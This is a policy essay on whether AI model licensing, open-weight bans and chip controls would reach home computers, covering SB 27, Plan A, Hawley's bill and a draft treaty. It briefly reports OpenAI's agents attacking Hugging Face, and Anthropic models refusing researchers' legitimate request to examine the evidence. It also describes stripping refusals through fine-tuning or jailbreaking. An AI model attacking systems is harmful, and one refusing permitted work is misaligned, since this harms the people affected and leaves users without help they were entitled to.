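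Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that officials could keep such a threshold accurate. Shortly after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which did better at mathematics and coding because it used more computation to answer each question. A few months later the much smaller o3-mini matched o1 in both subjects, although it probably took far less than 10^26 operations to train. Several copies of a small model can also work on a problem together. A threshold that tracked the largest training runs would not account for any of these gains.

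Capability tests deal with that problem directly, since they measure what a model can do. Anthropic's draft bill, apparently the one Sacks criticized, would block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Almost every model people train or fine-tune at home would pass. But a pure capability test has no minimum for computing power, so it would apply to a dangerous model on a gaming card as much as to one in a data center, without anyone lowering a threshold. The performance clause in the early version of SB 1047 could have had the same effect.

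Such tests are also hard to use to decide whom the law covers. A developer has to test a model to learn whether the law applies, which is a burden for a hobbyist. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous abilities usually emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that companies would have a reason not to look for them.

Kaplan, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, considers pretraining loss a "far better" measure of capability than training compute, but warns that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reported that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index.

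In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler proposed using compute and capability tests together. They argued that training compute works best as a first filter, because a developer can estimate it before training and an outsider can check it. Models above the threshold would then be examined more closely, and the results, rather than the operation count, would determine the developer's duties. Small users would be unaffected as long as the threshold stayed high. Officials might feel less need to keep it high, though, since the developer of a harmless model would face little burden beyond the tests. The arrangement would also miss any dangerous model below the threshold, and Kaplan's figures suggest that the number of capable models there is growing.

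A rule that applies to large companies best protects people at home. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text covers a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Cheaper training lets small developers do more without spending more, so it doesn't bring them closer to that figure. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect legislators to find it easier to keep track of a handful of large companies than of rapidly changing models.

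For example, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on December 7, 2026. The bill would limit the share of their computing that the largest developers use for AI research, and make them wait before using a new model in that research. It isn't a licensing bill, but it faces the same problem with thresholds. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year. Zvi notes that the government would decide how the limits change over time, so they could become much stricter. Even then, they would apply only to developers that meet both conditions.

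Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but fear that companies will avoid its limits by doing their research with models trained on less than 10^25 FLOP. They think algorithmic progress is probably already fast enough for a new model below that threshold to beat the older, larger models that the bill would let companies use, so they want legislators to remove or revise the exemption for smaller models. This reasoning, which comes from people who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, is also behind the claim that thresholds would gradually have to fall. But if legislators removed the exemption and kept the spending test, the rules would cover more models from the same companies and still would not apply to home computers.

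Under a spending test, however, a small company can train a dangerous model without being covered. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 216 in three years. A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost less than $500,000, even if chips got no cheaper. Lifland and colleagues already see a version of this problem in SB 27, because startups could do AI research with the largest developers' models and pass the results back to those developers. Legislators could lower the spending limit, but even $500,000 a year would be far more than people spend on a home computer.

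## Could people still download and run open models?

A licensing law that doesn't regulate home computers can still limit what people run on them, because anyone who wants a capable model at home depends on companies to publish the weights. This indirect version of the claim has more support than the other two. It is mostly true of models above a licensing threshold, so how many models it affects depends largely on where the threshold is set.

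### Conditions that open models can't meet

A license to release a model binds the developer, not the people who download it, but its conditions can affect them. A regulator might require the developer to watch for misuse, keep the model's safeguards working and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. A company that runs the model on its own servers can comply, much as Anthropic did when it shut off Fable, but one that has published the weights can't, because it doesn't control the downloaded copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that users can also get past the safeguards by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means wording requests so that it answers when it should refuse.

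A law can stop open-weight models without mentioning them, as Zvi Mowshowitz concluded about the high tier of the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft. Legislators can avoid this by applying a license condition only to copies the developer controls, as the final version of SB 1047 did with its shutdown duty. But then the government can't have a dangerous model withdrawn once people have downloaded it, which may have been its main reason for wanting a license.

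### Which open models are above the thresholds?

Some proposals exempt open models. OpenAI's 2023 plan would have let open-source projects work without licenses below a capability threshold, and the White House's voluntary framework of August 2026 excludes open models, at least for now. The U.S. Senate text of S. 2938 would make developers take part in testing before they publish weights, but it would not require them to monitor or withdraw the model afterward, so an open developer could comply. The Sanders-Casar bill is stricter on open models because officials could refuse to approve a release at or above 10^25 FLOP.

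Few leading open models have been above even that lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are all between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24. A 10^25 threshold would have covered the largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, but not these newer, better models. A 10^24 threshold would have covered all of them.

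The best open models may now be reaching the size at which the Sanders-Casar bill would require approval. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Moonshot's K2.5 has about one trillion. If Moonshot used the same amount of data and the same share of active parameters for both, training K3 took roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, though that is only a guess.

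### What Gladstone AI recommended

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan that a consultancy wrote for the US State Department, is one of the clearest proposals to outlaw publishing weights. The department did not adopt the plan as its own view. The executive summary calls for criminal liability and an agency with licensing powers, and it names open-access models as one reason that AI is especially likely to spread.

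The full plan went further, recommending a ban on open-sourcing the weights of advanced models, according to The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*, which cited TIME. DailyAI reported more cautiously that the government "should consider" making such releases illegal. Both accounts included possible jail time for violations.

Zvi's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024) describes a plan that sorts models into four tiers by training compute. The second tier starts at 10^23 FLOP, the third at 10^24 and the fourth, which developers could not train, at 10^25. Zvi assumed that publishing weights would be forbidden in the third tier, and thought the thresholds were far too low because GPT-4 would have been in the fourth. One of the plan's authors replied that the figures were "solely examples and not actual recommendations." Zvi accepted the correction but warned that people would treat them as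 proposals anyway.

The example also shows how a fixed test-score threshold can cover models that people run at home. A second-tier model would have moved up to the third tier if it scored 70 percent on MMLU, the multiple-choice test. A model with 32 billion parameters would have entered the second tier after about 520 billion tokens of training, far fewer than developers now use. By August 2025 one model of that size, LG's EXAONE 4.0, had scored 82 percent on a harder version of the test, according to Epoch AI, and it could run on a single gaming graphics card. If officials had kept the example's numbers and Zvi's reading was right, publishing that model would have been illegal.

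Later in 2024, the Commerce Department's NTIA took a different approach, advising the government to gather evidence about open weights before acting. The Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* describes this as monitoring without mandatory restrictions. NTIA wanted officials to track how long capabilities took to spread from closed models to open ones, and it kept the option of limiting access later.

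### Plan A's ban on new open models

Plan A proposes a ban instead of a license. After 2030, the United States and China would stop letting big companies train new open-weight models. AI Futures Project describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and no government has adopted it. Scott Alexander, who helped write the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, defended the ban on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 but called it "a genuine cost to freedom."

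Alexander first suggests that there may be little to lose. The newest open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and if a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may not want to give it away. This is plausible for the largest models, but training to any given level of capability gets cheaper over time. The ban would therefore stop a company from publishing a model that cost $100 million to train in 2030 and was probably much better than today's open models.

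Alexander also expects governments to act even without Plan A. The administration let Fable return only after Anthropic added safeguards, which wouldn't work for published weights. In July, Alexander expected open models to match Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Most open-weight models are Chinese, so an American rule against hosting them would do little, but the Chinese government could stop its companies from making them. On this view, new open models already depend on a few Chinese companies and on their government continuing to allow them.

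Plan A would replace open weights with a requirement that companies publish their research. Any company with enough computing power could then build a comparable model, which is meant to keep one government from controlling what AI can say. AI Futures Project predicts that under the plan, about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power by 2035. Alexander is less confident, because a government could pass the ban on open weights without requiring companies to publish their research, and foreign companies usually block American customers when Washington tells them to.

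The substitute would also do little for someone with a single graphics card, because they might have ten companies to choose from instead of three but would still be using somebody else's computer.

*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, AI Futures Project's reply to a critic, gives two reasons for preferring open research to open weights. Training code and data are easier to check for hidden problems than weights, which are a huge set of numbers. Training the refusals out of a finished model also takes far less computation than training an unrestricted one from published code. The second reason is hard to dispute, but commenters objected to the first. One preferred to have the weights because more of the existing methods for studying a model's inner workings need them. AI Futures Project then conceded that most of the training data would be in a database that people couldn't fully audit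 without AI's help.

AI Futures Project doesn't seem to consider the ban essential. When another critic objected that people would be able to run advanced models only on monitored computers, one of the plan's authors replied that it "would still work OK without the open-weights ban." Supporters of Plan A could therefore drop the ban, which is the part that would restrict home users most, and keep the rest.

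### Copies people already have

A model on someone's drive keeps working whatever happens to its developer's license. Alexander writes that under Plan A open models would become scarce because companies stopped training them, "not because anyone will check your computer to look for them." Most release rules likewise limit the supply of models without checking people's computers, but a few proposals also cover possession.

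| Proposal | New open-weight models | Copies people already have |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework, August 2026 | Not covered | Not covered |
| S. 2938 | Developer must take part in testing before publishing, above 10^26 FLOP | Probably unaffected, though the word "owns" leaves some doubt |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Need federal approval at or above 10^25 FLOP | Illegal to keep if the system has a listed trait |
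| Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft | Need a permit in the high tier, which they could hardly get | Exempt if the system existed before the law |
| Plan A | Big companies may not train them after 2030 | Unaffected |

Keeping an old copy would make up for only part of the loss. The owner could still fine-tune it and connect it to new software, but hosted models would keep improving. If home models were a year behind when companies stopped publishing, then two years later they would be about three years behind, apart from any improvements hobbyists made.

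### Would Hawley's bill make downloading DeepSeek a crime?

Senator Hawley introduced a different bill on January 29, 2025, eight months before S. 2938. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, his office presented it as a response to DeepSeek, whose low-cost model had just sent American technology stocks down. Alarming accounts soon followed, including DigiAlps' *20 Years in Jail or 1 Million Fine*. Another, *Hawley's AI Bill Proposes Jail for Downloading Chinese AI Models*, reported that the bill would punish people who "knowingly download AI models like DeepSeek."

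The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would ban "the importation into the United States" of AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. "Technology" includes software, so the ban would almost certainly cover a Chinese model's weights. The bill doesn't mention downloading, possessing or running a model, and it's unclear whether a download would count as an import. The bill borrows definitions of "export" and "reexport" from existing law but doesn't define "importation."

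Downloading weights from a server in China looks a lot like importing them. Downloading the same file from an American server is less clear, since someone else brought the file into the country and the download doesn't cross the border. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that digital files sent over the internet were not "articles" under an older trade law. That ruling wouldn't help a defendant much here, because Hawley's bill refers to software and intellectual property rather than "articles."

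The bill borrows its penalties from the Export Control Reform Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Prison would require a willful violation, which usually means the person knew they were breaking the law. Someone who downloaded DeepSeek without knowing about the ban shouldn't face prison, but they could face a civil penalty, which doesn't require willfulness and can reach $300,000 or more. The headlines describe a prosecution that is possible under a plausible reading of the bill, but they present that reading as the bill's plain meaning. A person who already had a copy when the ban took effect would not have imported anything after that.

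Other parts of the bill could affect open models too. One section would forbid Americans from transferring information about AI research directly to or from Chinese companies, with fines of up to $1 million for individuals. That might cover someone who downloads a technical paper from DeepSeek's own site. The bill would also ban exporting AI technology to China, with no exception for technology that is already public. An American company that posts weights for anyone to download makes them available in China, so the ban might stop American companies from releasing open-weight models at all.

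The import ban covers graphics processing units and hard drives if the maker built them to run AI. Because many graphics cards are assembled in China, the bill could make new ones harder to buy, depending on how officials interpret that condition. It wouldn't affect cards people already own.

In *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, Gupta and Reddie (2025) called the bill "sweeping" and warned that it could hurt American technical dominance instead of protecting it. The Commerce Department would have to write rules within 90 days of enactment, and those rules might exclude ordinary downloads. PolicyRisk's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* still lists the bill as only introduced, and it will lapse in January 2027 with this Congress's other unfinished bills.

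The administration may not need a new law to limit Chinese models. SiliconANGLE reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the White House could sanction Chinese open-weight laboratories. It also reported that the Commerce Department had considered adding several of them to its Entity List, and that this would in effect have stopped American companies from using their models without a license. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a listed company, not what they download from it, so much of the effect would probably have come from companies' caution.

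### How far behind are the models people can run at home?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, which *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as a slight widening. The May gap was eight points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the top open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

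Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to keep trailing closed ones and cautions that a single number doesn't show which abilities they lack. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

Most people can't run those models at home, though. Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes even with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, which would fill the memory of 44 RTX 5090 cards. A licensing rule that stopped companies from publishing models of this size would mainly hurt businesses, universities and people who rent servers.

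Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on one RTX 5090 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months before. It added that the real lag might be longer because developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) also suggests a longer lag, even though Osman's company works on local AI, which gives Osman every reason to be optimistic. It forecast that in about 18 months one RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM 5.2. If GLM 5.2 was itself about four months behind the closed frontier, the full lag would be nearly two years.

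Models with around 32 billion parameters would rarely need a license under a compute threshold, because a model that size would have to train on 52 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and ten times as many to reach 10^26. But developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones. Alibaba's chat version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. DeepSeek trained the same base model on answers from its much larger R1, and that version scored 62 percent, according to Epoch AI. If nobody could publish the large models, outside developers would lose some of the best sources of training data for small ones.

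Companies could still distill their own unpublished models into small ones and release those. Google already keeps Gemini closed while publishing the smaller Gemma models. Home users might therefore do fairly well under a license based on training compute, if companies still wanted to publish small models. A license based on capability could block the release of small models too.

### What people would lose

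People who run a model at home don't have to trust a company with their conversations. Alexander cites a case where about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who had written about gun violence. The company decided not to, and the user later killed eight people in Canada. The case shows that strangers may read what people type into a hosted chatbot, though many readers will wish OpenAI had acted on what its staff saw. Companies can promise not to keep conversations, and Plan A would require this for some consumer services, but users would still have to take the company's word for it.

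Researchers also need models they can inspect. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a joint letter published by a group of technology companies in July 2026, argues that open weights let many people find a model's flaws and develop safeguards. *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, an opinion piece in The Daily Wire, describes a case from the same year in which researchers wanted AI to help examine the evidence after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Two of Anthropic's models refused, so the researchers used the open-weight GLM-5.2.

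Özcan and colleagues propose several levels of access instead of a choice between open and closed. A company might give the weights to approved researchers first and to everyone else later, if at all. That would preserve much of the research but wouldn't help hobbyists, and approval takes time that people responding to an attack may not have.

The same letter, which Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that open weights encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. The 18 days without Fable support the point about control. AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* points out that companies such as Nvidia, IBM and Dell have a commercial interest in open weights, because they sell more computing when there are more usable models.

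Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models, but Dario Amodei says the company has never advocated banning open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good." If both sides mean what they say, they disagree mainly about which models are dangerous and who should decide.

### What nobody could take back

The case for limits starts from how easily people can remove a model's safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open models that people have deliberately altered to remove refusals. Making them takes little skill or money. Developers also have no shared standard for deciding when a model is safe to publish.

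There is now evidence that open models can do real damage. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them as updates, so an attacker could have broken into a computer when its owner clicked a single link. Z.ai, which developed GLM 5.3, can't refuse such requests or ban users who run the model on their own machines, as a closed service could.

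Supporters of open release can answer that closed models had this ability months earlier, which gave software makers time to prepare. Software makers could also shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. An American release license wouldn't have stopped GLM 5.3, since a Chinese company made it. Americans might have lost their own open models and gone on downloading Chinese ones. These answers are good for software flaws but much weaker for biological weapons, since defenses against those take years to build.

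A regulator that refuses a release can allow it the following year, but a company cannot recall weights once it has published them. This favors caution when nobody knows what a model can do. But officials could use the same argument against every new model, so the joint letter asks them to tie protections to demonstrated harms. A licensing requirement that expired unless officials showed a specific danger would partly address both concerns, though hobbyists would still have to wait.

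Zvi argues that restricting a few developers now is the way to avoid the government control of home computers that critics fear. If dangerous models spread freely, Zvi expects governments will eventually feel forced to control "any device capable of doing inference," which would include home computers. This prediction about politics is hard to test, and the government's inaction on Kimi K2.7 is some evidence against it. But people who mainly want to keep officials away from home computers can't assume that opposing every release license is the safest course.

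## Would controls on chips reach privately owned hardware?

Unlike a model license, a chip control binds whoever makes, sells, ships or owns the hardware, including people who have nothing to do with AI. Governments could adopt either without the other, but the two are often paired because a government that requires licenses has to find anyone who trains without one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to detect violations such as "a training run that has not received a license." Some depend on inspecting data centers or agreements about advanced hardware.

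*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for regulating AI through chips. Anyone can copy data, code and finished models, but chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold. Large clusters are hard to hide, and only a few companies make the best chips. The paper also recommends limits on how governments use this power. One is to exclude small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing, which would exempt almost everything people own at home. Some later plans draw this line less clearly.

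### Sixteen H100s, or 38 gaming cards

The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval for those above 10^22, and limit hardware. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a facility that its government has declared and inspectors can visit. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, and would then keep a register of their locations and, where possible, the chips' serial numbers. Owners would keep their chips, but someone with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data center and use it remotely.

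The treaty's training rules would not restrict ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning counts as training under the draft, but a run below 10^22 FLOP needs no approval, and fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about 1/2,000 of that. Above that threshold, American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The treaty would set a separate limit for models that existed before it, banning further training above 10^23 FLOP.

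Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s partly to spare individuals. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they note that a few old game consoles would not put anyone over the limit. But owners of gaming cards could exceed it for much less money. The draft measures capacity as export law does, by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a rating of 15,840. An RTX 5090's highest rating is 6,704, based on 1,676 trillion 4-bit operations per second. By this measure, 38 RTX 5090s exceed the limit, and they would cost about $76,000 at the launch price of $1,999 each.

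| Line in the draft treaty | RTX 5090s needed to cross it, by rating | By 16-bit speed alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that governments should try to monitor: more than 1 H100 | 3 | 5 |
| Cluster limit the drafters might switch to: more than 8 H100s | 19 | 38 |
| Cluster limit: more than 16 H100s | 38 | 76 |

Hardly anyone has 38 top gaming cards at home. Together they would draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly what 18 average American households use. An animation studio, an esports arena or a university laboratory might well have that many in one building, and the definition covers chips in the same place even if nobody uses them for AI. It also covers chips in different places that are networked to work on the same task, so a large enough pool of volunteers' home computers would count.

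Some of the draft's other wording could reach individuals. Its definition of AI chips includes GPUs and neural processing units, which are now in many phones and laptops, and may include other hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. Another article requires countries to give 14 days' notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips, whether domestic or international," and to wait for approval. Taken literally, this would cover the sale of a used graphics card to a neighbor. Scher and colleagues evidently don't intend that, since they write in their notes that the draft stops short of registering every loose chip and every sale, and that an annex would have to define AI chips more precisely. But the articles would bind countries and the notes would not, so whether the treaty covered privately owned hardware would depend on the annex.

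The cluster limit could also fall. The head of the treaty's technical body could change it immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

Scher and colleagues accept much of the gradual claim. They assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and conclude that the size of cluster inspectors must monitor would fall at the same rate. The limit would then drop from 16 H100s to a single RTX 5090 in about 3.3 years, or in about two years at the sixfold rate Ho and colleagues estimate. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting research into more efficient training, including methods for training across many scattered computers. Home computers would stay outside the inspection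 system, but people would not be free to develop such methods.

### Plan A's factories, buyers and kill switches

Plan A puts most of its rules on companies. AI Futures Project's *Plan A* imagines that the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligence. Each country then needs to know where the other's chips are. Astral Codex Ten lists the main chip rules:

- Factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections.
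- Companies that buy the chips do the same, and need permission to resell them.
- Data centers register, pass inspections and protect themselves against cyberattacks.
- Data centers that train models publish basic facts about their work, such as the size of each training run, and let others verify what code they are running.
- Either country can eventually halt the chips' work at any time, using cryptographic software.

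According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips went to inspected sites, and each country could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips were at such sites. If the world total were today's roughly 20 million H100s, the remaining 1.5 percent would be 300,000 chips. Because the plan tolerates that many missing chips, inspectors wouldn't need to search homes for the last few. The interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI in large data centers that countries could declare.

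Plan A's treatment of consumer hardware depends on how much of it the world makes. A frontier training run would need 5 to 10 percent of today's phones and computers. If an economic boom greatly increased production, that many devices would be a smaller share of the total and easier to gather in secret. Under Plan A, governments would therefore consider two measures if production seemed on track to double. They could cap the number of consumer chips and make manufacturers trade permits, or require a redesign that made the chips unsuitable for training AI. They could also do both, capping only the chips that manufacturers hadn't redesigned.

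Scott Alexander, who defends Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that production would double by the mid-2030s even without a boom, so the cap is a real possibility under the plan. A boom could bring it forward. AI hardware is expected to grow enormously under the plan, with a US cap in 2032 of 5 billion "H100-equivalent GPUs," as quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*. That is about 250 times today's world total.

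Alexander tells people worried about their laptops that they would pay a tax but would not need a license. That seems right, since the permits would apply to manufacturers, and owners would see only higher prices. A chip redesign is more intrusive because it affects what people can do with a computer after they buy it. One reader of Astral Codex Ten feared restrictions built into home hardware more than confiscation. Another asked how a chip could block linear algebra for AI but allow it for graphics, since both consist mostly of multiplication and addition.

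Manufacturers can make a chip worse at AI without making it incapable. Nvidia already does this to its gaming cards, which run at half speed in the 16-bit arithmetic most common in training and have no fast direct links to other cards. Software restrictions have worked less well. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one of them. By the following year, outsiders had found ways around it on the others. A redesign would probably stop most people from training large models, but not the determined groups the rule is meant to stop.

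Plan A could also affect hobbyists sooner, through the resale rule. Some people build home computers from old server parts, which get cheap when data centers replace them. One of Alexander's readers had used such a machine since 2016. If companies needed permission to resell AI chips, hobbyists might never be able to buy today's H100s secondhand, even once the chips were far behind the frontier. The MIRI draft is stricter. It would count surplus and broken chips as working ones until officials certified their destruction, and it would ban salvaging or reselling the parts without authorization.

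### What is an AI chip?

Alexander describes AI chips as very different from normal consumer hardware. An H100 costs about $40,000, so anyone whose computer cost less can be fairly sure it doesn't contain one. This test is useful for people worried about a laptop, but less useful for owners of the best gaming and workstation cards.

A contributor to the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a related draft treaty, wrote that the difference between an H100 and the top consumer GPUs is probably less than tenfold. The contributor expected the treaty to cover some desktop cards that Nvidia markets for AI, and considered a ban on the best consumer GPUs tolerable if necessary, but thought banning laptops would be very costly or impossible. Few supporters of chip controls have said so plainly that the controls might cover privately owned hardware.

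| | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | Nvidia RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main market | Data centers | Professional workstations | Gaming computers |
| 16-bit speed, trillions of operations per second | 990 | About 500 | 209.5 |
| Rating under export rules | 15,840 | About 8,000 | 6,704 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Fast direct link to other chips | Yes | No | No |
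| Power | 700 watts | 600 watts | 575 watts |
| Price | $30,000 to $40,000 | About $8,500 at launch | $1,999 at launch |

The contributor is right about speed, since the H100 leads the RTX 5090 by less than fivefold in both 16-bit speed and export rating, and the gaming card is faster per dollar. Alexander is also right that the chips suit different work, since gaming cards are poor at the fast data exchange that frontier training requires. The workstation card makes the distinction even less clear, because it has more memory than an H100, costs less than a third as much, and fits in a desktop computer.

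Legislators could distinguish AI chips from others by a physical feature. Scher and colleagues mention high-bandwidth memory, an expensive type stacked close to the processor. Of the cards in the table, only the H100 has it. A rule limited to chips with large amounts of this memory would exempt every current gaming card, however fast, but chipmakers could then design an AI chip without it. Scher and colleagues think there is no "bright line" between AI chips and others, so they base their cluster limit on total computing capacity.

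A rule based on capacity is harder to avoid but covers more hardware as ordinary chips improve. If gaming cards got a third faster every year, one card would match an H100's rating after about three years. One of Alexander's readers asked whether the distinction would still be clear once ordinary hardware could train a model as capable as Mythos. Another replied that laws often draw arbitrary lines, such as the number of rodent hairs that the Food and Drug Administration allows in apple butter. An arbitrary threshold can work, but someone has to keep raising it if the rule is meant to exclude gaming computers.

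Manufacturers also design products to fall just below a line, which can lead officials to widen the rule, as happened with American export controls. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips that had both a rating of at least 4,800 and very fast links to other chips. Gaming cards had slow links, so the rule left them out. Nvidia then sold versions of its data center chips with slower links in China. A year later the department dropped the test for links, which brought the RTX 4090, with a rating of about 5,300, under the rule. Nvidia responded with a gaming card for China that fell just under the line, and later did the same with the RTX 5090. So in closing a loophole for data center chips, officials did extend a control to a gaming card, as people who make the gradual claim would predict. But the control covered only the fastest cards and applied only to exports.

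### Would enforcement mean surveillance?

Alexander denies that Plan A would create a surveillance state and compares its chip rules to those for controlled substances such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies record each sale in a database that doctors can check. These rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14 and most people never notice the inspections. Alexander expects chip factories to be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies. The chip rules might raise the price of AI chips by a few percent.

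The comparison with drug rules works well for factories and cloud companies. It is less reassuring for individuals, because drug rules follow the product to the last buyer, who needs a prescription and appears in the database. Possessing the drug without a prescription is a crime. Plan A avoids placing similar rules on individuals because the last buyer of an AI chip is usually a data center. If officials ever treated gaming cards like AI chips, the cards' owners would face rules much like those for drugs, which is what critics fear.

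Opponents of strict controls argue that AI chips differ from uranium. Uranium has two main uses, bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the fuel and the power plants without knowing what anyone does with the electricity. An AI chip is itself a general-purpose tool. One specialist in AI workloads, who had advised the federal government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to detect or block only the excessively risky uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that probably none exists. The specialist thought strict controls would intrude on everyone's privacy and give whoever ran them enough power to make authoritarian rule permanent, but still considered some export controls and customer checks justified.

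Researchers are trying to build something close to what the specialist couldn't find. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes tamper-resistant mechanisms inside AI chips that could prove a chip was following agreed rules without revealing its owner's data. Anyone could check the designs, so rival governments wouldn't have to trust each other or the manufacturer. Scher and colleagues want such mechanisms, but by late 2025 they knew of no significant progress toward them and thought good versions were two to five years away. Until then, the treaty they propose would rely on inspectors with physical access.

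How much inspectors need to know depends on what they are looking for. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow network cables can make large-scale training impractical without anyone reading the data. The specialist's objection therefore has much less force against a rule that only limits the scale of training than against a rule about dangerous uses of finished models, where an inspector can't tell a request for help with a virus from a request for help with homework without seeing some of the content. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes both the size of a training run and what people use a system for among the things governments might want to check. Scher and colleagues focus on training but expect that controls on running models would be more invasive, if they became necessary.

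Enforcement also focuses more on individual owners as clusters get smaller. Satellites can find a site with 10,000 H100s, and interviews with builders and technicians can help confirm what it contains. For a cluster of 16, Scher and colleagues expect the most useful methods to be sting operations, black-market monitoring, and programs that pay owners to hand over or store their chips. They expect informers and sales records to help somewhat. They also suggest adding location tracking to security updates, so owners would have to accept it to keep their chips patched. They would give governments two years to register clusters of 16 chips and would never register single chips.

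Thierer's warning of "Orwellian" surveillance therefore seems exaggerated for a rule about clusters of 10,000 chips but fairly plausible for one about clusters of 16. At the lower limit, police would be investigating people who had bought a few dozen expensive cards, including many with ordinary reasons for owning them. The cluster limit probably affects privacy more than whether the rule covers chips or models.

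### Computers that never go online

Remote controls raise a separate problem for air-gapped systems, which are computers deliberately kept off the internet. Hospitals, companies and intelligence agencies may use them for sensitive data. The 2023 forum post on signed drivers suggested that GPUs should need regular permission to run. A commenter objected that any chip that had to contact a server would stop working in an air-gapped system, and that whoever gave the permission could also switch off any critical infrastructure that used the chips.

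Supporters have a good answer to the first problem. The chip needs only a valid permission, which someone could carry in as a small signed file, so it doesn't need a connection. It would check the signature itself and run until the permission expired. This doesn't answer the second point, because an official could still shut the system down by not issuing the next file.

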